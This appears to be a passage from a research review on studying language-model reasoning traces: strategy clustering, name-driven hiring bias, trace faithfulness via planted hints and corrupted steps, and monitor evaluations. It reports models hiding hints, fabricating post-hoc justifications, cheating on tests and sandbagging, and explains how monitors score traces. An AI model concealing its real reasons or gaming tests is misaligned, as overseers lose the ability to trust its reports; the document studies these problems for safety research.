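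The graph outperformed the methods without clustering because it did better on prefixes that almost always led to the same outcome. On prefixes with a nearly even split, those methods had smaller errors than the graph, but only because they predicted between 30% and 50% for most prefixes. The test drew its prefixes from the same traces used to build the graph. Unless the developers excluded each prefix's own trace, that trace was a perfect match and would have helped every method that searched the traces. The result is modest evidence that the clusters preserve useful information. It also suggests that more text does not always help. On the one puzzle where the developers gave Gemini all 1,000 traces, at a cost of about $280, it did slightly worse than with 20.

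Sentence embeddings may lose some of what distinguishes one line of reasoning from another. *SliceGraph* (2026) uses a white-box method to map many attempts at one problem, connecting points in different traces where the model's activations are similar. It reports that differences between families of solution routes were visible in the activations but compressed in a version that used sentence embeddings.

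### Grouping traces by strategy

Algorithmic step clustering is coarser and identifies which strategy the model is using at each point. A strong model such as Gemini 3 reads about 100 of the 1,000 traces, lists the main strategies and supplies keywords for each. A program then searches all the traces for these keywords and assigns the text between matches to the most recently matched strategy, ignoring switches that last less than a couple of sentences. This produces a short sequence of strategies for each trace, and a graph with arrows weighted by how often the model moves from one strategy to another. An earlier version, in which a language model labelled the traces directly, proved brittle.

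As a check, they wrote prompts whose graphs they could predict. One made the model choose between two hypotheses, each with its own follow-up steps. The graph had the expected tree shape, with no arrows between the follow-up steps of opposite hypotheses, and some arrows back to the hypotheses where the model had reconsidered. Another prompt asked for the minimum of x² + y² when x + y = 10. Calculus, completing the square and other methods all lead to x = y, and the graph converged on that step.

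These checks show that the method recovers structure that is already obvious in the text. They are weaker evidence that it works on problems where nobody knows the strategies in advance, because the list of strategies depends on what one model found in a tenth of the traces.

On the earlier hexadecimal problem, the method found two strategies, counting bits digit by digit and converting the number to decimal first. Many traces switched between them repeatedly. Sentence 13, the influential sentence in the earlier example, made one of these switches, so an apparent turning point in one trace may be part of a common pattern.

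### Reasons that vary with a candidate's name

Pooling can also reveal influences not mentioned in any single trace. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé appeared under four names, stereotypically those of a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. They chose eight résumés on which the model's decision varied (on average, 46% of its answers were yes) and generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name. They then resampled once from each sentence.

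For each résumé, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and grouped the sentences into 32 clusters by embedding. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the probability of a yes when the model writes one of its sentences:

Effect(C) = average over sentences sᵢ in C of [ P(yes | trace up to sᵢ) − P(yes | trace up to sᵢ₋₁) ]

This measure can be positive or negative, unlike counterfactual importance. A single occurrence of a sentence gives only −1, 0 or 1, because there is one rollout on each side, but averaging over a cluster reduces the noise. When the yes rate is near one half, the average over 1,000 occurrences has a standard error of about two percentage points.

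Sentences reminding the model that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the yes rate for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 points. Macar and colleagues think these reminders lowered the standard, since an interview is not a job offer. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Yet 99% of traces containing it ended in a no, so simply ranking sentences by their correlation with the answer would have put it near the top.

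The smaller effects are less trustworthy. "Okay, let's see" lowered the yes rate by 1.6 points for one résumé and raised it by 2.0 for another. Macar and colleagues name overqualification as one of the most common reasons for a no, yet "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the sentences with the most positive effects on the yes rate for four of the eight résumés. Perhaps the model tends to write it after noting the candidate's seniority, which has already made a yes less likely.

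Ethnicity and gender almost never appear as reasons in the traces, but the names affected which other reasons did. Macar and colleagues compared the Black female and white male names, the two groups whose outcomes differed most in earlier research. Clusters of sentences that raised the yes rate tended to appear more often for the Black female names, which is consistent with the direction of the bias in the decisions. The correlation between a cluster's effect and the difference in its frequency was 0.25.

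They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap between names the sentences account for. This method compares the total gap with the gap that remains after accounting for which sentences appear. For example, if the yes rates differ by 8 percentage points and 1.8 points remain, the sentences account for 77.5% of the gap. The average share across the eight résumés was also 77.5%, using 16 clusters for each, but the result was statistically significant for only five résumés.

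The 77.5% figure is probably too high. The mediation analysis uses no resampling, so it cannot separate sentences that change the decision from sentences that only state it. A cluster of verdicts like "Therefore, the answer is no" would statistically account for much of the gap, even though such sentences don't show why the decisions differ. The correlation does use resampling, but it is weak. Together, the two results make it plausible that the model's bias works partly by changing which facts about the candidate the model focuses on.

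### Labels that apply to any trace

Clusters are specific to one prompt, so to compare traces across questions or models, researchers need labels that apply to any trace, such as the labels for plans, calculations and expressions of doubt in *Thought Anchors*.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) divides the traces of DeepSeek-R1 into stages. The model first restates the problem, then works through to a first answer in what the paper calls the bloom cycle. It may then reconsider that answer in any number of reconstruction cycles before settling on a final one. GPT-4o labelled 400 traces from four kinds of task, and the researchers inspected its labels. R1 spent about as long restating the problem in every kind of task, and the large differences between tasks were in how long it spent on reconstruction.

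In much of the reconstruction, R1 went back over reasoning it had already done, which the paper calls rumination. On a problem about seating eight people at a round table, R1 quickly reached the right answer of 720, then got 240 in its second cycle and 480 in its twentieth. The paper measures rumination as the share of five-word sequences that are repeated, which requires no labels. R1 ruminated more on harder mathematics problems, and there was some evidence that it also ruminated more when its answer was wrong.

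*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) uses the categories of verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and backward chaining (working back from the goal). It argues that a model that already shows these behaviours improves more under reinforcement learning, in which training rewards successful attempts, and that the behaviours help cause the improvement. Backtracking and verification mattered most in its experiments with the number game Countdown, and the paper predicts that the useful behaviours will differ by task.

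Researchers have no agreed list of categories and choose them to suit their purpose. *TRACES* (2026) had a language model suggest labels freely, then merged them by hand into 13 or 14 types of step, to stop the reasoning early when more of it would be wasted. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) builds categories that help identify which of two models wrote a trace. A scheme made for one model may also fit another badly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while gpt-oss follows a very different pattern.

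Labels can at least make traces easier to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) displayed traces as interactive diagrams organised by the R1 stages. The 18 participants in the study understood the model's approach better and with less effort from the diagrams than from the raw text.

### Whether the labels predict anything

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested whether labels are related to correct answers. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 traces from 15 small open-weight models for nine behaviours. For each behaviour b they computed

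Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Models trained to reason corrected themselves in 21–55% of traces, compared with 3–15% for comparable models without that training, and expressed uncertainty in 25–85%, compared with 4–28%. Yet both behaviours were poor predictors of success. In the text-only models, self-correction had a lift of 12 percentage points and expressing uncertainty had a lift of −14. Confidence calibration, where a model's stated certainty matches the strength of its reasoning, had a lift of 80 points.

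That last figure may be inflated, because GPT-4o had access to the correct answer while labelling. It may have been more likely to label a confident trace overconfident when the answer was wrong, in which case part of the lift would result from the labelling itself.

Hard questions could also distort the comparison, since they produce both more doubt and more errors. To control for this, Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight Qwen3-4B traces for each of 250 mathematics problems. In the reasoning version of the model, the link between uncertainty and errors disappeared, and the advantage of self-correction rose to 27 points. Self-correction is an ambiguous sign because it shows both that something went wrong and that the model tried to fix it. Among traces with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction had a 39-point higher chance of a correct answer.

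Patterns that no one has named may predict more than labels do. Ivanova and colleagues set nine tasks, most of which involve predicting a model's behaviour or detecting an intervention from its reasoning. They compared GPT-5.2, which read each trace, with simple classifiers trained on many labelled examples. A classifier that used only word frequencies beat GPT-5.2 on data unlike its training examples, averaged over the seven main tasks. One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. When GPT-5.2 had to answer yes or no, it answered yes for at least 97% of the prefixes, although yes was correct for only half. Ivanova and colleagues tested only one model as the reader, and a better model or prompt might improve the result, but a classifier trained on word frequencies from many traces can evidently use information that a careful reader of one trace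 can miss.

### How reliable the labels are

Labelling by hand is impractical at this scale. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), for instance, covers 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning. Researchers therefore have a language model do the labelling and check a sample against human judgement. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

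which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Agreement on labels varies widely. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between human and automatic labels on coding traces. In *BiasTrace* (2026), which labels reasoning associated with biased outputs, kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.84, and the researchers dropped two labels with lower kappas. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.14 on 56 steps taken by AI agents. The human annotator marked 8 of them as reasoning and the model marked 18.

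*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) automatically labels the relations between reasoning steps, such as whether one follows from another or repeats it. The labels agreed with those of a panel of annotators (kappa 0.82), but the check covered only 95 relations and left out long traces, where repetition is most common.

Raw agreement between two labelling methods can be misleading when one label dominates. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) sorts steps into reflection, backtracking and everything else, and finds that language models and a keyword search agree on more than 85% of them. Two methods that each put a random 90% of steps under "everything else" would agree on over 80% by chance. A keyword search also cannot show whether a model that writes "wait" goes on to change anything. *Distillation,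 Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counts such phrases only to compare conditions, and describes the count as a surface measure.

### Text or computation

Even a perfectly reliable label may describe only how a trace is written. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* points out that R1 learned partly from filtered and corrected examples of reasoning, so its apparently human habits may come from the choice of examples. A model can learn to write "let me verify that" where such phrases usually occur, whether or not it checks anything.

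Nyandwi and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict several of their labels from Qwen3-4B's activations better than chance. This is weak evidence that the labels describe the model's computation, because the activations also encode the text the model has just written.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared labels based on the text of a trace with labels derived from the activations of the model that wrote it. Three language models labelled 300 cases from the text, and each pair agreed on 77–82% of them. Their majority label matched the activation-based label in only 24% of cases. The paper concludes that some steps read like genuine deliberation without playing that role in the computation. The mismatch shows that readers of a trace can agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with what happens inside the model, though it does not show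 which method is at fault, because the activation-based labels may also be wrong.

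## Testing whether a trace reports what produced the answer

A trace is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. A faithful explanation can leave out most of the internal computation, as long as it includes everything that decided the outcome. Many researchers assume that traces meet this standard. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces, and it identified 217 that built a method or a safety argument on that assumption.

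No single experiment tests the whole definition. Suppose a model usually answers A to a question, but when the prompt adds that a professor favours B, it writes a page of argument for B and never mentions the professor. One test is whether the trace mentions the cause of the answer, and this trace doesn't. A second is whether the answer depends on the trace, which a researcher has to check by changing the trace and seeing whether the model still answers B. A third is whether a reader could use the trace to predict the model's behaviour, for instance that it would answer A without the remark about the professor. A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another, and much of the dispute about faithfulness comes from treating one test as a substitute for the others.

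### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. Barez and colleagues describe one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even where it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by up to 36%. Their traces contained arguments for the chosen option but never mentioned the pattern. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) uses a similar design for medical questions. The prompt contains three worked examples whose answer is always B, followed by a question with a different answer. In a control condition, the correct answers in the examples keep their original random positions.

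Most later studies put the hint into words. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of the remaining cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

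Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young applied the same six types to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from GPQA Diamond and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B are equally large, but they acknowledged the hint 81.0% and 56.3% of the time.

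DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the rates differ because the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the standard for acknowledgement was broader. The higher rates are therefore not evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025.

The results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging the hint. Young scored the traces in two ways, which gave different results. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program accepted any trace with a phrase typical of the hint, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

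| Hint | What the prompt claims | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag gives this option as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
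| Unethical | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the phrase search, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. Much of the gap for the professor hint presumably comes from traces that mention the professor but then attribute the answer to other reasons. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) labels traces that mention and discard the hint separately from those that rely on it and those that never mention it.

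With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, models acknowledged hints that involve breaking rules more often than hints that exert social pressure. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The acknowledgement rate for one type of hint is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will acknowledge other influences.

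A trace that doesn't mention the hint may still be accurate, because the model might have switched answers anyway. Young compared one run with the hint and one without it, and any added sentence can change a borderline answer. Repeating each condition many times would show how often the model switches anyway.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on whether the researcher reads the trace or only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Many closed models return only an answer and perhaps a summary, so an outsider could easily conclude that a model had concealed a hint that was openly acknowledged in its trace.

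### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Testing whether the answer depends on the trace requires changing the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed traces in four ways, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged only four sentences.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" begins by cutting the trace off after each sentence, making the model answer, and counting how often that answer matches the one it gives after the full trace. If the answers match from the start, the trace did not change the answer. The score is the area over the curve that plots the share of matching answers against the share of the trace the model received. It is 0 if every partial trace already gives the final answer, and it is higher the later the model settles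 on that answer. Algebra problems from the AQuA dataset scored 0.44, and easy school science questions scored 0.02.

Next, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning so that it contained a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one algebra problem, the assistant had to take 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as before, with scores from 0.52 down to 0.07.

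Lanham and colleagues made two further edits to test why traces help. Replacing the trace with a string of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computing time alone does not explain the benefit. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, so the model apparently wasn't storing information in its exact choice of words. They also found that, on most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their traces.

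Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, attribute the variation between tasks to difficulty. They took questions that the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On GSM8K, where its normal accuracy is 86.5%, the model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases. This rate was 22.3% on MMLU, where its accuracy is 74.8%, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks where its accuracy is 57.9%. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology questions to 53.7% on global facts questions.

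Jia and Mu point out a flaw in their comparison between datasets. They had changed numbers and operations in the GSM8K traces but inserted false statements in the others, so the type of edit might explain the difference. They therefore tested the missing combinations. False statements in GSM8K traces misled the model in 6.5% of cases, while changed numbers in a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard misled it in 64.5%. In their statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8%. That may understate the effect of the type of edit, because on the same arithmetic task, false statements misled the model in at most about 24% of cases.

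Difficulty also affects whether a model can notice a mistake, because a model can recompute a step it finds easy but may have nothing to check a hard step against. The rate at which errors carry through therefore reflects both how much the model uses the trace and how well it can correct it. Jia and Mu tried to separate errors that the model silently ignored from errors that it openly corrected. Among errors that did not carry through, the share labelled as silently ignored ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the instructions to the model that did the labelling. The count of errors that did carry through is much more reliable, since two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they checked.

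Models also ignore their own mistakes when researchers don't intervene. Arcuschin and colleagues documented this pattern in 2025. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 to work out the perimeter without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

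An answer can depend on the trace as a whole but not on any one step. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 mostly recent models. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of GSM8K problems when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first, but removing a sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. They conclude that the particular steps are interchangeable, but redundancy seems a better explanation, as in the earlier experiments that edited single steps.

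Their highest scores may also overstate how much the model depends on each step. When o4-mini classified film reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence of its reasoning changed its answer in 88% of cases, and a single sentence on its own recovered the answer in only 1.6%. Guessing between the two labels would recover it about half the time, so a figure near zero suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. That would make it look as if it depended on every step.

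### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

When a hint changes the answer but the trace never mentions it, the hint may have acted directly on the answer, with the trace playing no part, or it may have changed the reasoning that led to the answer. Macar and colleagues tested these two possibilities by transplanting traces from one prompt to another.

They gave MMLU questions to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model from *Thought Anchors*, and had it answer each one 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. The hint was a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each problem, they picked by hand one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then did the following for every sentence of each trace:

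1. Cut the trace after that sentence.
2. Place the partial trace under the same question, this time without the hint.
3. Generate 100 rollouts and record how many reach the hinted answer.

Under the new prompt, the hint can affect the answer only through the text that the model wrote while it could see the hint. The more of this text the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. Across all the generated traces, the token "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint, so the hint also made the model less likely to stop and reconsider.

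Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At many points in a trace, the model chooses which fact to recall, how to frame it and whether to backtrack, and the hint slightly biases each choice. The steps cannot be absurd, because a model without the hint continues from them instead of immediately backtracking. The trace can therefore be a fair record of the considerations that led to the answer but omit why the model chose them over others.

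The gradual rise is limited evidence because Macar and colleagues selected 40 traces that all ended in the hinted answer. A trace that argues for an option will push a model towards it whether or not a hint inspired the argument. The experiment is good evidence that the text moves the model towards the hinted answer. The lower frequency of "Wait" is better evidence that the hint changed the text, because it comes from all the traces, not just the selected ones.

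Exame (2026), reporting on this research, distinguishes leaving out a hint from making up a reason. Barez and colleagues describe a clear case of a made-up reason, from a white-box study by Lindsey and colleagues. A model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its trace reported a cosine of 0.8 and derived 4 from it, but its activations showed that it had started from the 4 and chosen 0.8 to fit. A reader can catch this by recalculating the cosine. Checking each step is much less useful when a hint nudges the model toward an answer, because every step may be defensible. Researchers can detect that influence by comparing many traces with and without the hint, much as the effect of a candidate's name showed up across thousands of traces in the résumé study.

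### Whether leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A transformer combines many influences in parallel, so any readable account of its computation has to leave some out. They ran the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the traces that accompanied switched answers did not mention the hint. They then applied other measures of faithfulness to the same traces.

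One measure replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces that had failed the hint test passed this one, and for Llama-3.2-3B the figure reached 60%. A white-box measure changes the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step, and counts the trace as faithful if unlearning any step changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that Zaman and Srivastava could test this way passed. For gemma-3-4b, the dots gave higher rates and unlearning gave lower ones, so the results of the alternatives to the hint test also conflict with each other.

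Zaman and Srivastava also split a hint's influence into a direct effect on the answer and an indirect effect that passes through the trace. Let x be the question and c the trace that the model writes for it. Let xₕ be the question with the hint, cₕ the trace written for that, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = average of [ p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c) ]

indirect effect = average of [ p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c) ]

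Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it sees neither the hint nor the trace written under it, 0.35 when it sees only the hint, and 0.40 when it sees only that trace. Subtracting the 0.10 baseline gives a direct effect of 0.25 and an indirect effect of 0.30. Macar and colleagues measured the indirect effect sentence by sentence.

The indirect effect of the professor hint was clearly above zero in all three models on all three question sets, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when a metadata tag revealed the answer, which is consistent with the model writing a justification for an answer it already has. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the tag was negative, meaning that the trace made the hinted answer less likely. Whatever led the model to that answer was therefore not in the text.

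A further argument in the paper is that a model may mention the hint if it gets more attempts. The measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k traces mentions it. If n of the sampled traces reach the hinted answer and m of those mention the hint, then for each question

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. For gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, the average rose to almost 0.9 with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take such increases as a sign that the traces were incomplete and not truly unfaithful.

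This argument is weak, because the score rises with k whenever any traces mention the hint. If 4 out of 40 traces mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.88, but someone who reads one trace will still miss the hint nine times out of ten. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curves for the metadata tag and for another hint, a visual marker on the suggested option, stayed nearly flat in the small models, which they would not expect if mentions occurred at random. But the curves would also be flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that traces which omitted the hint were longer than those which mentioned it, so a shortage of space cannot be the whole explanation.

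Zaman and Srivastava's own scoring also has problems. The model they used to detect mentions of the hint was right in only 36% of the traces it flagged, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that did mention the hint. They disclose this, and they got the same result when they repeated their comparison of measures on traces that contained no words from the hint.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem but argue that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds white-box evidence that the concepts driving an answer do not always appear in the trace. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Zaman and Srivastava show convincingly that answers can depend on traces that leave out a hint. Under the definition that Barez and colleagues use, such traces are still unfaithful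 because they omit something that decided the outcome. The trace may help a reader learn which argument led the model to B, but it does not show that the model would have answered A without the professor's hint. The hint test is the right way to find that out, provided that its result is not presented as a measure of faithfulness in general.

### Which answers a study counts

Some studies analyse only the questions that a model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that this can bias the result. Let C be 1 if the model answers the original question correctly and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if the model responds properly when someone edits a step, meaning that its answer changes to the one the edited step implies. The score among correct answers is E[AC]/E[C], where E stands for the average over all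 questions. The score over everything is E[A]. The difference between them is

E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if proper responses are more common on questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and responds properly to edits on 80% of those and 50% of the rest. The score is 68% over all questions and 80% over the correctly answered ones, so filtering for correct answers raises it by 12 points.

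Pan and Pan measured this gap on arithmetic problems, where a program can compute what the answer should be after any edit. The gap was positive in all four models they tested, and was 7.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3 over 1,000 problems. Problems with more operations were harder in both respects, which accounted for 43% of the gap, but Pan and Pan could not explain the rest. Outside such artificial tasks, there is usually no way to compute what the answer should be, so the size of the bias in most published studies is unknown.

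The bias from testing only questions the model answered correctly may also vary in direction. A model has to calculate well to respond properly to an edit, so counting proper responses favours the questions it can already answer. Jia and Mu instead counted how often a model follows a wrong step, which becomes more common as questions get harder. They also started only from correct answers, which excluded about two-fifths of the questions on BIG-Bench Hard, presumably the hardest ones for the model. If the trend continues among those, their figure of 40.9% is too low.

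Hint tests count only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. In Young's study, the share of hints that caused a switch ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The models' acknowledgement rates are therefore measured on different sets of questions, so differences between the rates can partly reflect differences between the questions.

### What readers find clear

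None of these tests asks whether people can make sense of a trace. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how clear traces are to people with how useful they are for training other models. They used questions about which events overlapped in time, and four types of trace:

- the original traces of DeepSeek-R1
- summaries of these traces by GPT-4o mini
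- explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote afterwards
- short, correct derivations generated by a program

They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each type of trace. R1's original traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. They then recruited 100 people, 25 for each type, and showed each person five examples. People rated whether they could follow each step without confusion, giving R1's traces 3.46 out of 5, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's derivations 4.84. R1's traces got the lowest ratings on every measure of interpretability and were the most mentally demanding to read.

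The participants also rated faithfulness, which here meant whether the reasoning was free of gaps and agreed with the facts in the question. They saw nothing that showed what had produced the answer. The program's derivations got the best ratings, although no language model had used them to reach an answer. Ratings like these measure how clear a text is, and a clear text can be a poor record of how a model arrived at its answer. When providers of closed models show summaries in place of traces, readers will probably find the summaries easier to follow and may trust them more for that reason.

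## How much a trace reveals, and how training changes it

A trace can still be useful when it leaves out part of what produced an answer. For example, if a model writes that it will edit the tests to make its code pass, a reader can predict that it will cheat. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a property of interest about a model's behaviour from what the observer can see, here mainly the trace. Researchers call the observer a monitor, and it is usually another language model.

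A trace can be faithful without being monitorable. Guan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a faithful trace in French is useless to a monitor that cannot read French. A trace can also support good predictions without being fully faithful. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace omits part of the computation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. It also depends on what the monitor is trying to predict, since a trace may make it obvious that a model cheated on a test but give no sign that a professor's remark swayed it.

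One way to measure how much a trace reveals is to grade its text. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed two grades in 2025: legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. A language model can assign both grades without anyone knowing what really produced the answer, which makes them easy to apply, but they can miss an influence that the trace leaves out. For example, if a model chooses option B because a professor in the prompt favours it, a trace that argues clearly for B and never mentions the professor is still legible and has full coverage, since a reader could reach B from the argument alone.

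### Testing predictions against known behaviour

Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, instead compare the monitor's predictions with facts that they can establish without reading the trace. Their suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- An intervention evaluation changes the prompt and measures whether the model's behaviour changes with it. In one of them, the model diagnoses a patient from case notes that either include or omit the patient's own opinion of what is wrong. The monitor has to say whether the opinion influenced the diagnosis. Hint tests follow the same design.
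- A process evaluation uses problems that have only a few known solutions. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three ways to solve it, each relying on particular theorems. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find one of these solutions in the trace.
- An outcome-property evaluation uses behaviour that leaves a clear mark on the result. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to detect this.

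The score is the true positive rate times the true negative rate:

score = P(monitor says yes | property present) · P(monitor says no | property absent)

A monitor that catches 80% of the runs with cheating and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25. Accuracy would be misleading here, because if a model cheats in 1% of its runs, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time. Accuracy also changes when a model starts to cheat more or less often, even if its traces stay just as informative. The product avoids both problems because it measures the monitor's success on cheating and honest runs separately.

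Process evaluations use only the true positive rate, because a model with a wrong answer may have followed a valid solution and made a slip. Intervention evaluations need a different adjustment, since a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it without the hint. Guan and colleagues sample the model repeatedly in both conditions and calculate the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must account for:

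minimum share = [P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)] / P(hinted answer | hint)

In their example, a model without a hint guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time in total. The minimum share is therefore (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or about 71%, and the monitor gets full marks for true positives if it flags at least that share of the hinted answers. But the hint decided 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of them. The rule is generous, because a monitor could miss a quarter of the cases in which the hint decided the answer and still get full marks.

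Noise can also produce a false trend. Guan and colleagues originally scored every problem on which the intervention seemed to have some effect. When an intervention has no real effect, about half of all problems still show a small positive one by chance, and the monitor's score falls because it doesn't detect an effect that doesn't exist. In an evaluation of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, traces seemed to become less informative late in one training run because the model had almost stopped sandbagging. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the 30 samples per condition to check that the effect is larger than noise would explain, and compute the score from the rest. Late in the run, too few problems passed this check for them to report a score.

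### Traces compared with actions

Guan and colleagues gave the monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, one of three views of each run: only the trace, only the actions (the final answer and any tool use), or both. The monitor predicted much better from the trace alone than from the actions alone in almost every setting, and it generally did best with both. Giving it more time to reason also helped more when it could read the trace.

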